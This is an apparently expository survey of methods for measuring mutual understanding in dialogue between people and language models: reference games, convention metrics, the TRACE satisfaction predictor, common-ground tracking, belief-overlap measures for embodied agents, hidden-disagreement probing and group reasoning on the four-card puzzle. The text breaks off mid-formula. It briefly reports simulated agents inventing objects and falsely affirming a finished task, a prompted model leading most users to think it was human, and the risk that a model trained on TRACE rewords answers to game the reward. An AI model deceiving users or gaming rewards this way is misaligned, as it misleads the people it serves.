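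When prompted to write shorter and shorter messages, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude did so but kept changing their wording. For one photograph, a human speaker shortened "dirty truck going towards the bridge" to "dirty truck" and kept using it. GPT-4's last three descriptions of the same photograph were "bridge construction", "overpass work" and "concrete mixer". The models both shortened their messages and settled on stable wording only when the prompt also included an instruction to reuse their earlier words.

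The models did better as listeners. When the photographs appeared once, with fixed labels from A to D, GPT-4 and Claude eventually chose correctly every time. But a listener can improve in this game without connecting the words to a picture. When Hua and Artzi replaced every photograph with a black square, the models still improved from about chance. After each guess, the models learned which label was correct, so they could match later descriptions to labels by their wording, for example by learning that "dirty truck" means B.

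GPT-4 did use the photographs when it had them. In another test, Hua and Artzi shuffled the photographs in the last round but kept the old answer key. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99.5 to 27.3 per cent, which would not have happened if it had only been matching words to labels.

### People and models naming the same things

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of two GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. The partners took turns describing ten tangrams over 50 rounds, split into five blocks in which each tangram came up once. After each round, they learned whether the matcher had chosen correctly.

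| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 by the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | About twice the human level by the end |

The two copies of GPT-5 clearly learned something during the game, since they failed almost half the time at first. They settled on stable descriptions but hardly shortened them. The human pairs had lower Jaccard similarity partly because they shortened their descriptions, which reduces the score.

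Pairs of a person and GPT-5 did worst, although people could succeed with other people and GPT-5 with another GPT-5. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, as in "the ice skater". Only 5 per cent of the descriptions in GPT-5 pairs relied on such comparisons, while the rest mostly listed shapes or mixed the two styles. Speakers stayed closer to their pair's previous description of a figure if it had worked, except when GPT-5 described figures to a person, where the difference was not significant.

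Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found less learning in a harder game. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to pick them out from a larger set and put them in the same order. Partners could exchange as many messages as they liked and kept the same roles for four rounds. Human pairs improved their accuracy from 80 to over 90 per cent while using fewer words. Pairs of GPT-5.2 reused at least 60 per cent of the content words in their descriptions, at least as much as people did, but their accuracy fell from 92 to 77 per cent. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 points per round.

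High overlap therefore did not guarantee success. Not all of the errors came from misunderstood words. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so a matcher could identify a basket correctly and still put it in the wrong place. The researchers had also turned off the model's private reasoning to make it reply faster. In follow-up games with reasoning turned on, pairs of GPT-5.2 scored between 83 and 100 per cent in every round, with no steady decline. There were at most two games at each setting, so these results are only weak evidence that reasoning could prevent the loss.

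Both studies used particular versions of GPT-5, and their results differ on whether two copies can learn to work together. In both studies, pairs of a person and a model, which matter most for an assistant, did worse than pairs of people.

### Does repetition go with success?

The interactive-alignment model predicts that people who repeat each other more should do better together. Reitter and Moore tested this on 128 recorded conversations from the Map Task, in which one person describes a route and the other draws it on a slightly different map. They measured success by how small the area between the two routes was. A program that used the length of the conversation and the amount of repeated wording and sentence structure explained about 17 per cent of the variation in success, compared with about 9 per cent for length alone. The program explained 14 per cent using only the first five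 minutes.

Repetition was a useful clue to success, though most of the variation in success had other sources. Repetition may not have caused success, since pairs who understand each other may find it easier to reuse words. Some of the repeated words were labels printed on the maps.

Reitter and Moore then looked at how strongly speakers repeated sentence structures within 15 seconds of hearing or using them. This short-term priming was unrelated to success (p = 0.91). They concluded that the repetition that mattered was slower adaptation over the conversation. That fits the idea that aligned partners do better, but it fits less well with the idea that quick, automatic priming produces the alignment that helps them.

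Which words people repeat also matters. In a 2012 experiment, Riccardo Fusaroli and colleagues had pairs solve a perceptual task by talking. Pairs who converged on vocabulary useful for the task did better, but pairs whose language was more similar in general did not. Two players who both start saying "the pink checkerboard" may have learned something about the puzzle, unlike two who both start saying "basically".

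Outside experiments, people may even avoid repeating each other's sentence structures. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, studied more than 100,000 turns of everyday British conversation. To estimate how much repetition happens by chance, they created artificial conversations by combining one person's real turns with random turns from elsewhere in the collection. After adjusting for repeated words, they found that people reused the structure of their partner's last turn less than chance would predict.

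One speaker in the collection says, "And it's Eileen's anniversary as well today," and the other replies, "Oh bugger Eileen!" The second speaker repeats the name but uses it to say something new. Healey and colleagues argue that people need to contrast, correct and elaborate to move a conversation forward, which they cannot do by copying. The study shows that divergence is a normal part of conversation, but the differences from chance were small and concerned grammar, so it does not show that people avoid each other's vocabulary. *Who Accommodates Whom?* describes a study of collaborative problem solving in which similarity of words and grammar fell over time while similarity of meaning rose.

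### Comparing partners with strangers

Artificial conversations can also show whether two models have developed shared names or just have the same vocabulary. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 42 human pairs and 45 GPT-5 pairs describing tangrams. They matched rounds from different pairs about the same figure at a similar stage of the game, then combined one speaker's turns from one pair with the other speaker's turns from another. Both speakers in an artificial pair have described the figure before, but never to each other. If a pair's shared names come from their own history, real partners' wording should overlap more than that of artificial pairs.

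Among human partners, about one in five turns contained an expression that both partners used, and the odds of such a turn were nearly seven times as high as in artificial pairs of strangers. For GPT-5, the average share of such turns was 97.9 per cent among real partners and 98.2 per cent among artificial pairs. Its descriptions were so long, at about 59 tokens per turn compared with 7 for people, that some overlap was almost inevitable. Late in the game, GPT-5's descriptions still had about 90 per cent of their original content words, while people's had shrunk to about 30 per cent.

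This is strong evidence against using raw overlap as a sign of understanding between models, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 makes no use of a shared history. A measure already at 98 per cent can hardly rise, and a finer measure of reused wording did show a modest gap between partners and strangers in the middle rounds. GPT-5 also had fewer chances to develop short names because the researchers ended a game if the describer revealed the target's label. As a result, GPT-5 pairs referred to each figure only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. Unlike the GPT-5 pairs that Jones and colleagues studied, these pairs succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, so they had little reason to change their descriptions.

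Adapting wording as people do does not guarantee success at a task. In the PhotoBook game, Imai and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted its wording in a more humanlike way than the GPT models did, but it had the lowest score.

### Should a model talk like a person?

Most of these studies treat human conversation as the standard, and some researchers score a model directly on how closely it resembles people. Others doubt that this is the right goal. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) proposes that a machine partner needs some way to record which names the partners have agreed on, which they are still negotiating and which they have ruled out, but it does not claim that the machine must copy human thinking. An evaluator could check that record without judging whether the machine sounds human.

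People also have a reason to be brief that models lack, because speaking takes them effort. Two copies of GPT-5 that exchange 56-word descriptions and succeed 99 per cent of the time have little to gain from shortening them. But a person needs effort to read 56 words to find one figure, and unnecessary changes of wording add to that effort. An evaluator can therefore value short, stable descriptions because they are easier on the listener.

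In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested how much it helps for GPT-5 to describe figures the way people do. They told it to compare the figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions short, and shorten them further as the game went on. Messages in its games with people became about as short as those between two people, and accuracy improved slightly, but accuracy and overlap were still well below those of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 playing together with the same instructions were brief and accurate, so brevity alone was not the obstacle. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models interpret the figures differently, so GPT-5 and a person may apply "leaping dancer" to different figures.

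With the ordinary prompt, 12 per cent of GPT-5's partners thought it was a person. The new instructions raised this to 59 per cent, and partners then did no better than guessing. A system that scored well on resembling a person could therefore lead users to expect more understanding than it has.

Developers can instead train a model directly for success and low effort. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) compares models trained to prefer descriptions the listener understands, shorter descriptions, or both. Training for brevity alone would reward a short description even if the listener chose the wrong picture. According to Jones and colleagues, models trained for both goals developed shared names with human listeners, although the model always did the describing.

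### Predicting satisfaction from the course of a conversation

Most conversations do not return to the same ten figures, so an evaluator needs other ways to describe how they develop. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, represent each turn as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and treat the conversation as a path through these points. If *d* is the distance between two embeddings, *Uᵢ* the user's *i*th message and *Mᵢ* the model's reply, then

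average of d(*Mᵢ*, *Uᵢ*)

measures how far the replies stray from the messages they answer. If this distance shrinks from turn to turn, the replies are becoming more relevant. Other features measure how much the model repeats itself, how long the turns take and how far the conversation drifts from a goal that the user wrote down.

Gooding and Grefenstette call the method TRACE. They trained a program to predict users' satisfaction ratings from these features, using about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant. They then tested it on pairs of differently rated conversations from users it had not been trained on. They measured how often it gave the higher-rated conversation the higher score, which random guessing would do half the time.

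| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Features of the interaction (TRACE) | 68.2% |
| Language model reading the transcript | 70.0% |
| Both combined | 80.2% |

The two methods showed no statistically significant difference, but their combination was significantly better than either alone. Gooding and Grefenstette conclude that the course of an interaction contains information that a reader of the text misses.

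But the comparison was not quite even. TRACE was trained on other users' ratings, while the language model was only prompted and had to give a whole number from 1 to 5 without reasoning first. It must often have given two conversations the same score, so some of the combined method's advantage may come from breaking ties. The interaction features might add less to a stronger judge, or to one trained on the same ratings.

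Satisfaction does not prove understanding either, as in the case of the hotel found by luck. Still, users gave lower satisfaction ratings when two of the model's replies were very similar, so repetition can be a bad sign. It often means that the model is stuck. Ratings were lowest when the conversation stayed on one subject but the replies became less relevant.

Gooding and Grefenstette propose using TRACE as a reward for training models, but they tested it only on finished conversations. A model trained to maximise TRACE might learn to reword an unhelpful answer instead of correcting it, because rewording would make its replies less similar.

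## Checking whether the participants believe the same things

Two people can settle on the same words, use fewer of them each time and leave satisfied, yet still mean different things. An evaluator therefore needs separate evidence of what each person believes. An observer can infer beliefs from a record of the conversation, a program can log what each participant sees and hears, or the evaluator can question the participants one by one.

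### Inferring beliefs from the record

The quickest way to infer whether participants understand each other is to have a judge give the conversation a single rating. In *Social Veil*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read conversations between two models and rate their mutual understanding from 1 to 5. They had told one of the models to communicate badly, for example by replacing names with vague pronouns. When the other model was GPT-4o-mini, this vagueness lowered the average rating from 4.56 to 1.76. A judge can see vagueness in the text, but it has no reason to lower its rating when two people interpret an ordinary word differently in a conversation that reads clearly.

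In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) instead tracked beliefs one at a time. Four people sit at a table. Three of them, the directors, each have a picture of a different side of a small Lego structure, but don't know which side it is. The fourth, the builder, has no picture but is the only one allowed to touch the blocks. The task ends when all three directors agree that what was built matches their pictures. It counts as a success only if the structure does match, so a group can agree and still fail.

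Annotators worked through ten recorded sessions. They noted each claim about the position of a block that someone expressed in speech, gesture or action, and marked who accepted, doubted or denied it. A program then worked out the common ground using three rules:

- Seeing is believing: what people perceive updates their beliefs.
- Acting is believing: what people do reveals what they intend.
- Saying is believing: what people say reveals what they believe.

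When at least two people accept a claim, the program adds it to their common ground. If one of them later doubts it, the program removes that person from the group that shares it. If someone denies it, the program deletes the claim. For example, if a director says that the green block goes on the red one and the builder puts it there, the claim becomes common ground between them. If a second director then nods, all three share it.

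Any of these rules can give the wrong answer. A director may say "okay" just to keep things moving, and a builder may put down a block to see whether anyone objects. Even when two people do accept a claim, it is common ground only if each knows that the other accepts it. It is reasonable to assume they know this at a table where everyone can see and hear everyone else.

Zhu and colleagues gave the annotations to three language models and had them predict either the structure or the group's common ground. They scored each prediction by its Dice overlap with the correct list. Dice overlap is twice the number of shared entries divided by the total number of entries in both lists, so two lists of ten entries with five in common score 0.5. The table shows the average overlap at the end of the session for the nine groups that succeeded. For the last column, the researchers used GPT-5 wherever GPT-5-mini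 left out part of its answer.

| Prediction | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini or GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, from actions only | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Structure, from speech, gestures and actions | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Common ground, compared with the rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Speech and gestures helped the models work out what the group had built, but the models' estimates of common ground seldom matched those produced using the rules. This doesn't show which estimates were wrong, because nobody asked the participants what they believed. The rule-based common ground had an overlap of only 0.37 with the finished structure. But the structure isn't a perfect standard either, since a block can stay on the table even if one director never understood why it was there.

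The tenth group failed after 54 minutes, while the others took an average of 7. For this group, Qwen and GPT matched the rules perfectly. Zhu and colleagues explain that the participants were so confused that they shared very little, so the models were right to list few beliefs or none. This may not fully explain the match, because the rules' list for this group had an overlap of 0.23 with its structure, so the list can't have been empty. In any case, a program that always reported no common ground would appear accurate on a group like this one.

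Other researchers have since had models play the game instead of observing it. In *CRAFT* (2026), models play all four roles. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) uses a similar game to study how cooperatively models communicate when they have different information. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) finds that some models that process images and text overestimate common ground in conversations where the partners have different information. An observer with this fault would miss the misunderstandings an evaluator wants to find.

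An observer also has to remember who knows what. Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frame of Reference* with 400 questions about conversations from two games. In Schlangen's MeetUp, two players try to find each other, and in the other game they look for differences between their pictures. Each question appears as one player's next remark, and the model has to answer as the partner. A question about the sofa in the second house "I" visited therefore has a different answer from one about the sofa in the second house "you" visited.

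Some questions depend on things that a player implied but didn't state. For example, if one player asks, "Is there a pink towel in your bathroom?", the other can infer that the asker has seen a bathroom with a pink towel.

Many conversations are too long for a model to reread in full, so the researchers also tested shorter records. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, averaged over four kinds of question.

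| What the model used | MeetUp | Spot the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 33.5% | 30.5% |
| A summary | 24.3% | 17.5% |
| Excerpts found by keyword search | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| A structured list of objects, relations and events | 30.5% | 16.5% |
| The whole conversation, with examples and advice in the prompt | 50.5% | 47.5% |

In the picture game, the two players' pictures were so similar that the models often merged them in the structured list, and a merged record can't be used to check whether the players' beliefs differ. The improved prompt, which told the model to keep each speaker's information separate, helped considerably. The models were small and open, with at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Mohapatra and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions don't fully test beliefs and assumptions.

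### Logging what each agent sees and hears

With software agents in a simulated world, an evaluator doesn't have to guess what each one has seen. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, put two agents, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, in a simulated house and gave them household tasks. The agents start in different rooms, and neither can see what the other sees. For each agent *i*, a program keeps two sets:

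- *Vᵢ* contains the rooms, furniture and objects that the agent has seen.
- *Bᵢ* contains everything in *Vᵢ*, plus anything its partner has mentioned to it.

To compare the agents, the researchers use Jaccard similarity, the measure that other researchers apply to shared wording:

observation overlap = |V₀ ∩ V₁| / |V₀ ∪ V₁|

belief overlap = |B₀ ∩ B₁| / |B₀ ∪ B₁|

Belief overlap minus observation overlap shows how much talking has added to what the agents both believe. Suppose a robot and a humanoid have each seen six things, four of which both have seen. They have seen eight different things between them, so their observation overlap is 4/8, or 0.5. The robot then mentions a lamp that only it has seen. The humanoid adds the lamp to its belief set, so belief overlap rises to 5/8, or 0.625.

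Now suppose the robot also mentions a vase and a clock that don't exist. They enter the humanoid's set but not the robot's, so the agents still share five things, but now out of ten. The two invented objects cancel the gain from the real one, and belief overlap falls back to 0.5.

Something similar happened in the experiment. The table compares pairs of agents run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Some pairs could not talk, some used an action for each message, and some could send messages without using an action.

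| Measure | Silent | Messages cost an action | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 70.6% | 52.9% | 41.2% |
| Both agents chose the same action | 94.1% | 1.5% | 22.4% |
| Observation overlap | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Belief overlap | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Added by talking | 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Added by talking, ignoring objects neither had seen | 0 | +0.19 | +0.06 |

When the agents talked to each other, they almost stopped duplicating each other's actions, but they completed fewer tasks. When each message used up an action, completion also fell for the other two models, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large.

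The silent agents had the highest observation overlap because both explored most of the house. A lower overlap can be a good sign, since an agent that learns from its partner where the lamp is doesn't need to look for it. An evaluator who rewarded overlap alone would favour pairs in which both agents search every room.

When messages cost an action, 66 per cent of the things agents mentioned were things neither had seen, and only 12 per cent were known to the speaker but new to the listener. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that invented objects cancelled the benefit of talking. The last row of the table supports this, but it comes from recalculating the overlap for the same conversations, so it doesn't show that agents who invented nothing would have completed more tasks. Some of the unseen things may also have been real objects that the agents hadn't found yet.

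The effect of invented objects also depends on which belief sets the formula adds them to. When the robot mentions the imaginary vase, the formula adds it only to the humanoid's set, as though the robot didn't believe its own message. If the vase and clock were added to both sets, belief overlap in the example would rise to 7/10, and the agents would seem to understand each other better the more they invented. The sets also contain things rather than facts about them, so a kettle in both sets counts as agreement even if one agent believes it is in the kitchen and the other believes it is in the entryway.

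In one episode with free messages, the agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put everything on a chair in the dining room. The robot said that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid reported that it couldn't find one, but then confirmed the robot's claim. When the robot later said that it didn't know where the kettle was, the humanoid told it that this part of the task was complete, and the robot accepted this. They gave up on the lamp and the backpack, and the humanoid said that it was placing the kettle on a chair.

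The agents completed none of this task, although a silent pair had completed 83 per cent of it. They agreed about the kettle, but both were wrong. An evaluator counting repairs would include this exchange, even though the repair replaced an honest admission with a false belief.

### Asking each participant separately

A log shows what information reached a participant, but not how the participant interpreted it. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it." The lead means an old version of the software library Torch, which the client still uses with the programming language Lua. The engineer agrees, then spends the week studying PyTorch, Torch's modern successor. Neither hesitates or contradicts the other, so an observer reading the transcript would find nothing to flag.

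Liu and colleagues call this kind of hidden disagreement an illusion of alignment. In their definition, each participant *i* has a public profile *rᵢ* (such as a job and areas of expertise), private goals *gᵢ*, and assumptions *aᵢ* that seem too obvious to mention. If *u* is the transcript and *x* is an issue at stake in the conversation, then

cᵢ(x) = C(x; rᵢ, gᵢ, aᵢ, u)

is what participant *i* would commit to on that issue. The hidden disagreements are the issues on which at least two participants differ:

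M = {x : cᵢ(x) ≠ cⱼ(x) for some i ≠ j}

The participants have an illusion of alignment if they appear to agree at the end of the conversation but *M* is not empty. In the example, *x* is which software the engineer should learn. The lead's answer is Lua Torch and the engineer's is PyTorch. Both heard the same conversation, so the difference must come from what each already knew or assumed.

To find such differences, a language model reads the transcript and the public profiles and writes multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers alone. In the Torch case, one question might be which software the engineer will study, with Lua Torch and PyTorch as separate options. If the lead and the engineer choose different options, the evaluator has direct evidence that they disagree. The model only has to identify possible disagreements, and nobody has to judge whether two differently worded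 answers mean the same thing.

To compare models at this task, the researchers needed conversations whose hidden disagreements they knew. For their benchmark, IoA-Suite, they had GPT-5.4 invent pairs of colleagues with conflicting assumptions and write meetings that touched on each conflict without exposing it. Gemini 3 Flash then played each colleague, using that person's private goals, assumptions and thoughts to answer the questions. When the answers differed, GPT-5.4 checked that the difference was meaningful and that neither the meeting nor an earlier question had already revealed it.

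The score, F1, combines precision and recall:

precision = questions that found a planted disagreement / (those questions + failed questions)

recall = planted disagreements found / all planted disagreements

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one of the 300 test conversations, Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, agree to "refresh the graph" in a program that detects suspicious trading. She expects him to run the existing program again on recent data, but he plans to change how the program builds the graph. This is one of four disagreements planted in the conversation. IoA-Prober-8B, a small model trained for the task, asked five questions. It found a different planted disagreement with each of four questions, and the fifth repeated an earlier one, so precision was 4/5, recall was 4/4 and F1 was 0.89.

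GPT-5.4 asked 12 questions about the same meeting and scored 0. Three of the questions revealed genuine disagreements, but these didn't affect the score because nobody had planted them. A low score therefore doesn't always mean the questions were useless.

The researchers also asked models simply to list the hidden disagreements. In another test, models wrote questions after seeing both participants' private goals, assumptions and thoughts. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

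| Model | Asked directly | Wrote questions | Wrote questions with private context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 43.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 28.0 | 76.4 |

GPT-5.4 gained 17 percentage points when the participants' answers decided whether a disagreement existed, and another 35 when it was given their private context. Even the small Qwen model did much better with that context than GPT-5.4 did without it. Missing information was a greater obstacle than weak reasoning. But a model that sees only a transcript cannot realistically be expected to reach 84.4 per cent, because the private context included the assumptions behind the planted disagreements.

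Sometimes a transcript doesn't show what the participants mean. In another test conversation, Nina and a colleague, Daniel, agree to run an "internal pilot" of an investment strategy. Nina means a trial on paper, while Daniel means one with real money. No reader could tell from the transcript who meant which, but a good questioner might still notice that the phrase was worth checking.

Ambiguous words cause only some disagreements. In IoA-Suite, 24 per cent were about the meaning of a term, while others were about the standard for success, the scope of a task or how to carry it out. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 pick out the four most ambiguous expressions in each conversation and ask about them, its F1 was only 9.7 per cent.

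The researchers built IoA-Prober-8B from Qwen3-8B, first training it on good questions written by GPT-5.4 and then rewarding it for a high F1. It scored 51.8 per cent without private context, but its lead over GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

### Hidden disagreements in real meetings

Liu and colleagues then studied 18 real working meetings with 43 participants. The meetings averaged 35 minutes and mostly concerned research or software. After each one, the participants separately answered three sets of questions, each written by a different model, without knowing which model wrote which set. They then saw the questions on which their answers differed, and each person marked whether each difference was a genuine hidden disagreement.

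In the study's best-known result, IoA-Prober-8B found 2.89 confirmed hidden disagreements per meeting. Only one participant had to confirm a disagreement for it to count.

| Who had to confirm it | IoA-Prober-8B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant | 2.89 | 1.89 | 1.67 |
| A majority | 1.89 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| Everyone | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Liu and colleagues defend the loosest rule by arguing that the person with the unusual interpretation may be the only one who recognises the disagreement. That is a fair reason not to require everyone to confirm it. But if one person sees a genuine disagreement and another sees a badly worded question, they also disagree about whether there is a disagreement. Even under the strictest rule, IoA-Prober-8B found more than one hidden disagreement per meeting, which is good evidence that they are common in meetings like these.

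It is less clear that all these disagreements were illusions of alignment. Liu and colleagues report that all the participants believed they had reached consensus, but they describe no question that measured this belief. The participants only judged whether each difference was genuine and unresolved, and rated the sets of questions. They may not have discussed an issue, or may have left it for later. An evaluator could check what people believed by asking them, before they see each other's answers, whether they think the meeting settled each issue.

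The real disagreements in the meetings also differed somewhat from the synthetic ones in IoA-Suite. People had different instances of the same thing in mind in 16 per cent of the IoA-Suite disagreements and 3 per cent of those in the meetings. Different standards for success accounted for 23 per cent in IoA-Suite and 32 per cent in the meetings. These percentages cover only the disagreements that the three models found, so other kinds may be missing.

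A more basic difference is that each synthetic participant's assumptions are written down in advance, while a real person may have no settled view until someone asks. When the researchers asked a synthetic participant the same question five times, about 97 per cent of the answers matched its most common one. IoA-Suite scores also did not predict IoA-Prober-8B's advantage over GPT-5.4 in practice. The two models scored about the same, but in meetings with real people IoA-Prober-8B found one more disagreement per meeting.

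### When the answers match

Different answers are fairly good evidence that participants disagree, but matching answers are weaker evidence that they agree, because the options may be too broad to separate two views. In GPT-5.4's question about the "internal pilot", one option mentioned both a "seeded model portfolio" and a "shadow strategy". Nina chose it with a paper trial in mind and Daniel chose it with real money in mind, so their disagreement stayed hidden.

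Even a precise match doesn't establish common ground. The lead and the engineer might both choose PyTorch while each expects the other to choose Lua Torch. They would agree without knowing it, just as Fred and Barney each knew about Betty's visit without knowing that the other did. Liu and colleagues told their simulated participants not to guess what the other person thought, so their benchmark tests only the participants' own beliefs.

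An evaluator could also ask each participant to predict the other's answer:

| Lead's answer | Engineer's answer | What each expects the other to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | PyTorch | PyTorch | They agree and expect to agree |
| PyTorch | PyTorch | Lua Torch | They agree without knowing it |
| Lua Torch | PyTorch | The same as their own answer | Hidden disagreement |
| Lua Torch | PyTorch | The other's actual answer | They know that they disagree |

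The last case isn't necessarily a problem. The engineer may accept the lead's view for the purpose of the task without believing it, as Bob does when he lets the remark about the martini pass. To test for acceptance, an evaluator should ask the engineer what they will do as well as which software they think is best.

In the first case, the lead and the engineer both choose PyTorch, but they will still waste the week if the client's program needs Lua Torch. Checking only whether their answers differ would miss this, just as it would have missed the two agents' false belief about the kettle. An evaluator who cares about the outcome has to compare the answers with the facts as well as with each other.

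Questions can also change what they are meant to measure. An engineer who sees both Lua Torch and PyTorch on a list may realise only then that the instruction was ambiguous, and may give an answer that differs from what they believed when the meeting ended. If the evaluator asks during the conversation, the participants may resolve a disagreement they would otherwise have missed.

Liu and colleagues used this effect to help teams of AI agents. After two copies of Qwen3-8B had discussed a programming task, each separately answered questions written by IoA-Prober-8B. If their answers differed, they had to explain their assumptions and discuss the task again. The share of tasks solved rose from 21.6 to 25.0 per cent, only five more tasks out of 148. On HiddenBench, a test of group reasoning, the share rose from 24.6 to 35.4 per cent. Just telling the agents to look for hidden disagreements led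 to more discussion but did little to improve results on either test.

Asking participants about their beliefs during a conversation can help them understand each other. A developer may want this help in the finished system, but an evaluator who wants to know how well participants understand each other without it should wait until the conversation ends to ask questions. If a project runs over several meetings, the evaluator can question some groups after every meeting and others only at the end. Comparing the groups' final answers would show how much the earlier questions had changed their understanding.

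## Measuring how a group reasons together

Matching answers can show that people agree, but not how they came to agree. One person may have worked out the answer while the others copied it, or everyone may have started with the same mistake. To distinguish these cases from joint reasoning, an evaluator needs to know what each person thought before the discussion, how those views changed during it, and whether the changes were improvements.

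### The four-card puzzle

Researchers can measure how a group reasons together using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They decide which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

People often choose A and 4, the kinds of card that the rule mentions. A is correct, because an odd number behind it would break the rule. But nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, which allows consonants to have even numbers too. The other card to turn is 7, because a vowel behind it would break the rule.

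*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) contains 500 typed conversations in which small groups discussed this puzzle. Each person answered alone, talked with the group and then answered again. The gain from discussion is the average score afterwards minus the average score before. A strict score gives 1 for exactly the right cards and 0 for anything else. A finer score gives a quarter of a point for each card a person correctly turns or leaves alone, so choosing A and 4 earns 0.5.

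After discussion, the share of exactly right answers rose from 11 to 33 per cent, and the finer score rose from 0.59 to 0.72. Tossing a coin for each card would average 0.5, so people working alone did only slightly better than chance. In 43.8 per cent of the groups where at least one person finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it, so discussion did more than spread the answer from someone who already knew it. However, everyone took part in a discussion, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

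Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rescored 100 of these groups and found that 24 ended in full agreement, 13 of them on a wrong answer. The number of groups in agreement also depends on whether an evaluator counts participants who never posted a message. About a fifth never did, and when Shao left them out, the share of groups in full agreement rose from 24 to 57 per cent.

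### Following a group from turn to turn

The gain compares only the beginning and end of a discussion. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) also defines measures of what happens during it. Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena discuss the four cards, and an assistant asks a question before each turn. It first asks, "Do we all agree?", then "What could be behind the 4 that would break the rule?", and finally "Could there be a vowel behind the 7?"

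| Person | Alone | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | A, 4 | A, 4 | A, 7 | A, 7 |
| Tom | A, 4 | A, 4 | A, 7 | A, 7 |
| Lena | A | A, 4 | A, 4 | A, 7 |

- **Gain.** Their finer scores alone are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, an average of 0.58. All three finish with 1, so the gain is 0.42.
- **Speed of consensus.** This is the first turn at which the majority's choice settles for the rest of the discussion. The majority chooses A and 7 from turn 2 onwards, so the answer is 2.
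- **Stability of the majority.** This is the Jaccard similarity between the majority's choices in consecutive turns. From turn 1 to turn 2, the two choices share one card out of three, which gives 1/3. From turn 2 to turn 3, nothing changes, which gives 1.
- **Size of opinion shifts.** If *p*ₜ(*c*) is the share of people who choose card *c* at turn *t*, the shift is Σ |*p*ₜ(*c*) − *p*ₜ₊₁(*c*)|. From turn 1 to turn 2, support for 4 falls from 1 to 1/3 and support for 7 rises from 0 to 2/3, so the shift is 1.33. The next shift is 0.67.
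- **Useful interventions.** This is the share of interventions after which the majority moves closer to the right answer. Only the second question does this, so the share is 1/3. The third question helps Lena, but the majority is already right.

Now suppose another group starts with the same answers, agrees on A and 4 at turn 1, and never reconsiders.

| Measure | Priya's group | Group that stays with A and 4 |
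|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| Turn at which the majority settles | 2 | 1 |
| Average stability of the majority | 0.67 | 1 |
| Total opinion shift after turn 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Useful interventions | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

An evaluator who rewarded quick, stable agreement would prefer the group that got the puzzle wrong. But large shifts are not necessarily good either, since a group that switched from 7 to 4 would shift as much as one that switched from 4 to 7.

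### Friction

The question about the 4 slows the group down so that it can examine an assumption. Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) call this friction in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*. A friction intervention prompts people to look at the evidence again and need not take a side.

Karadzhov and colleagues labelled an utterance "probing" if it provoked discussion without adding new information. Probing made up 17.3 per cent of utterances in groups that found an answer no member had at the start, compared with 14.4 per cent in groups where someone already knew it. The difference is small, and people may simply ask more questions when nobody knows the answer.

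To train a model to intervene, Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o describe points of disagreement in conversations, write possible interventions and rate them. They then trained Llama-3-8B on pairs of better and worse interventions with a method they call FAAF, which minimises

loss = (1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))²

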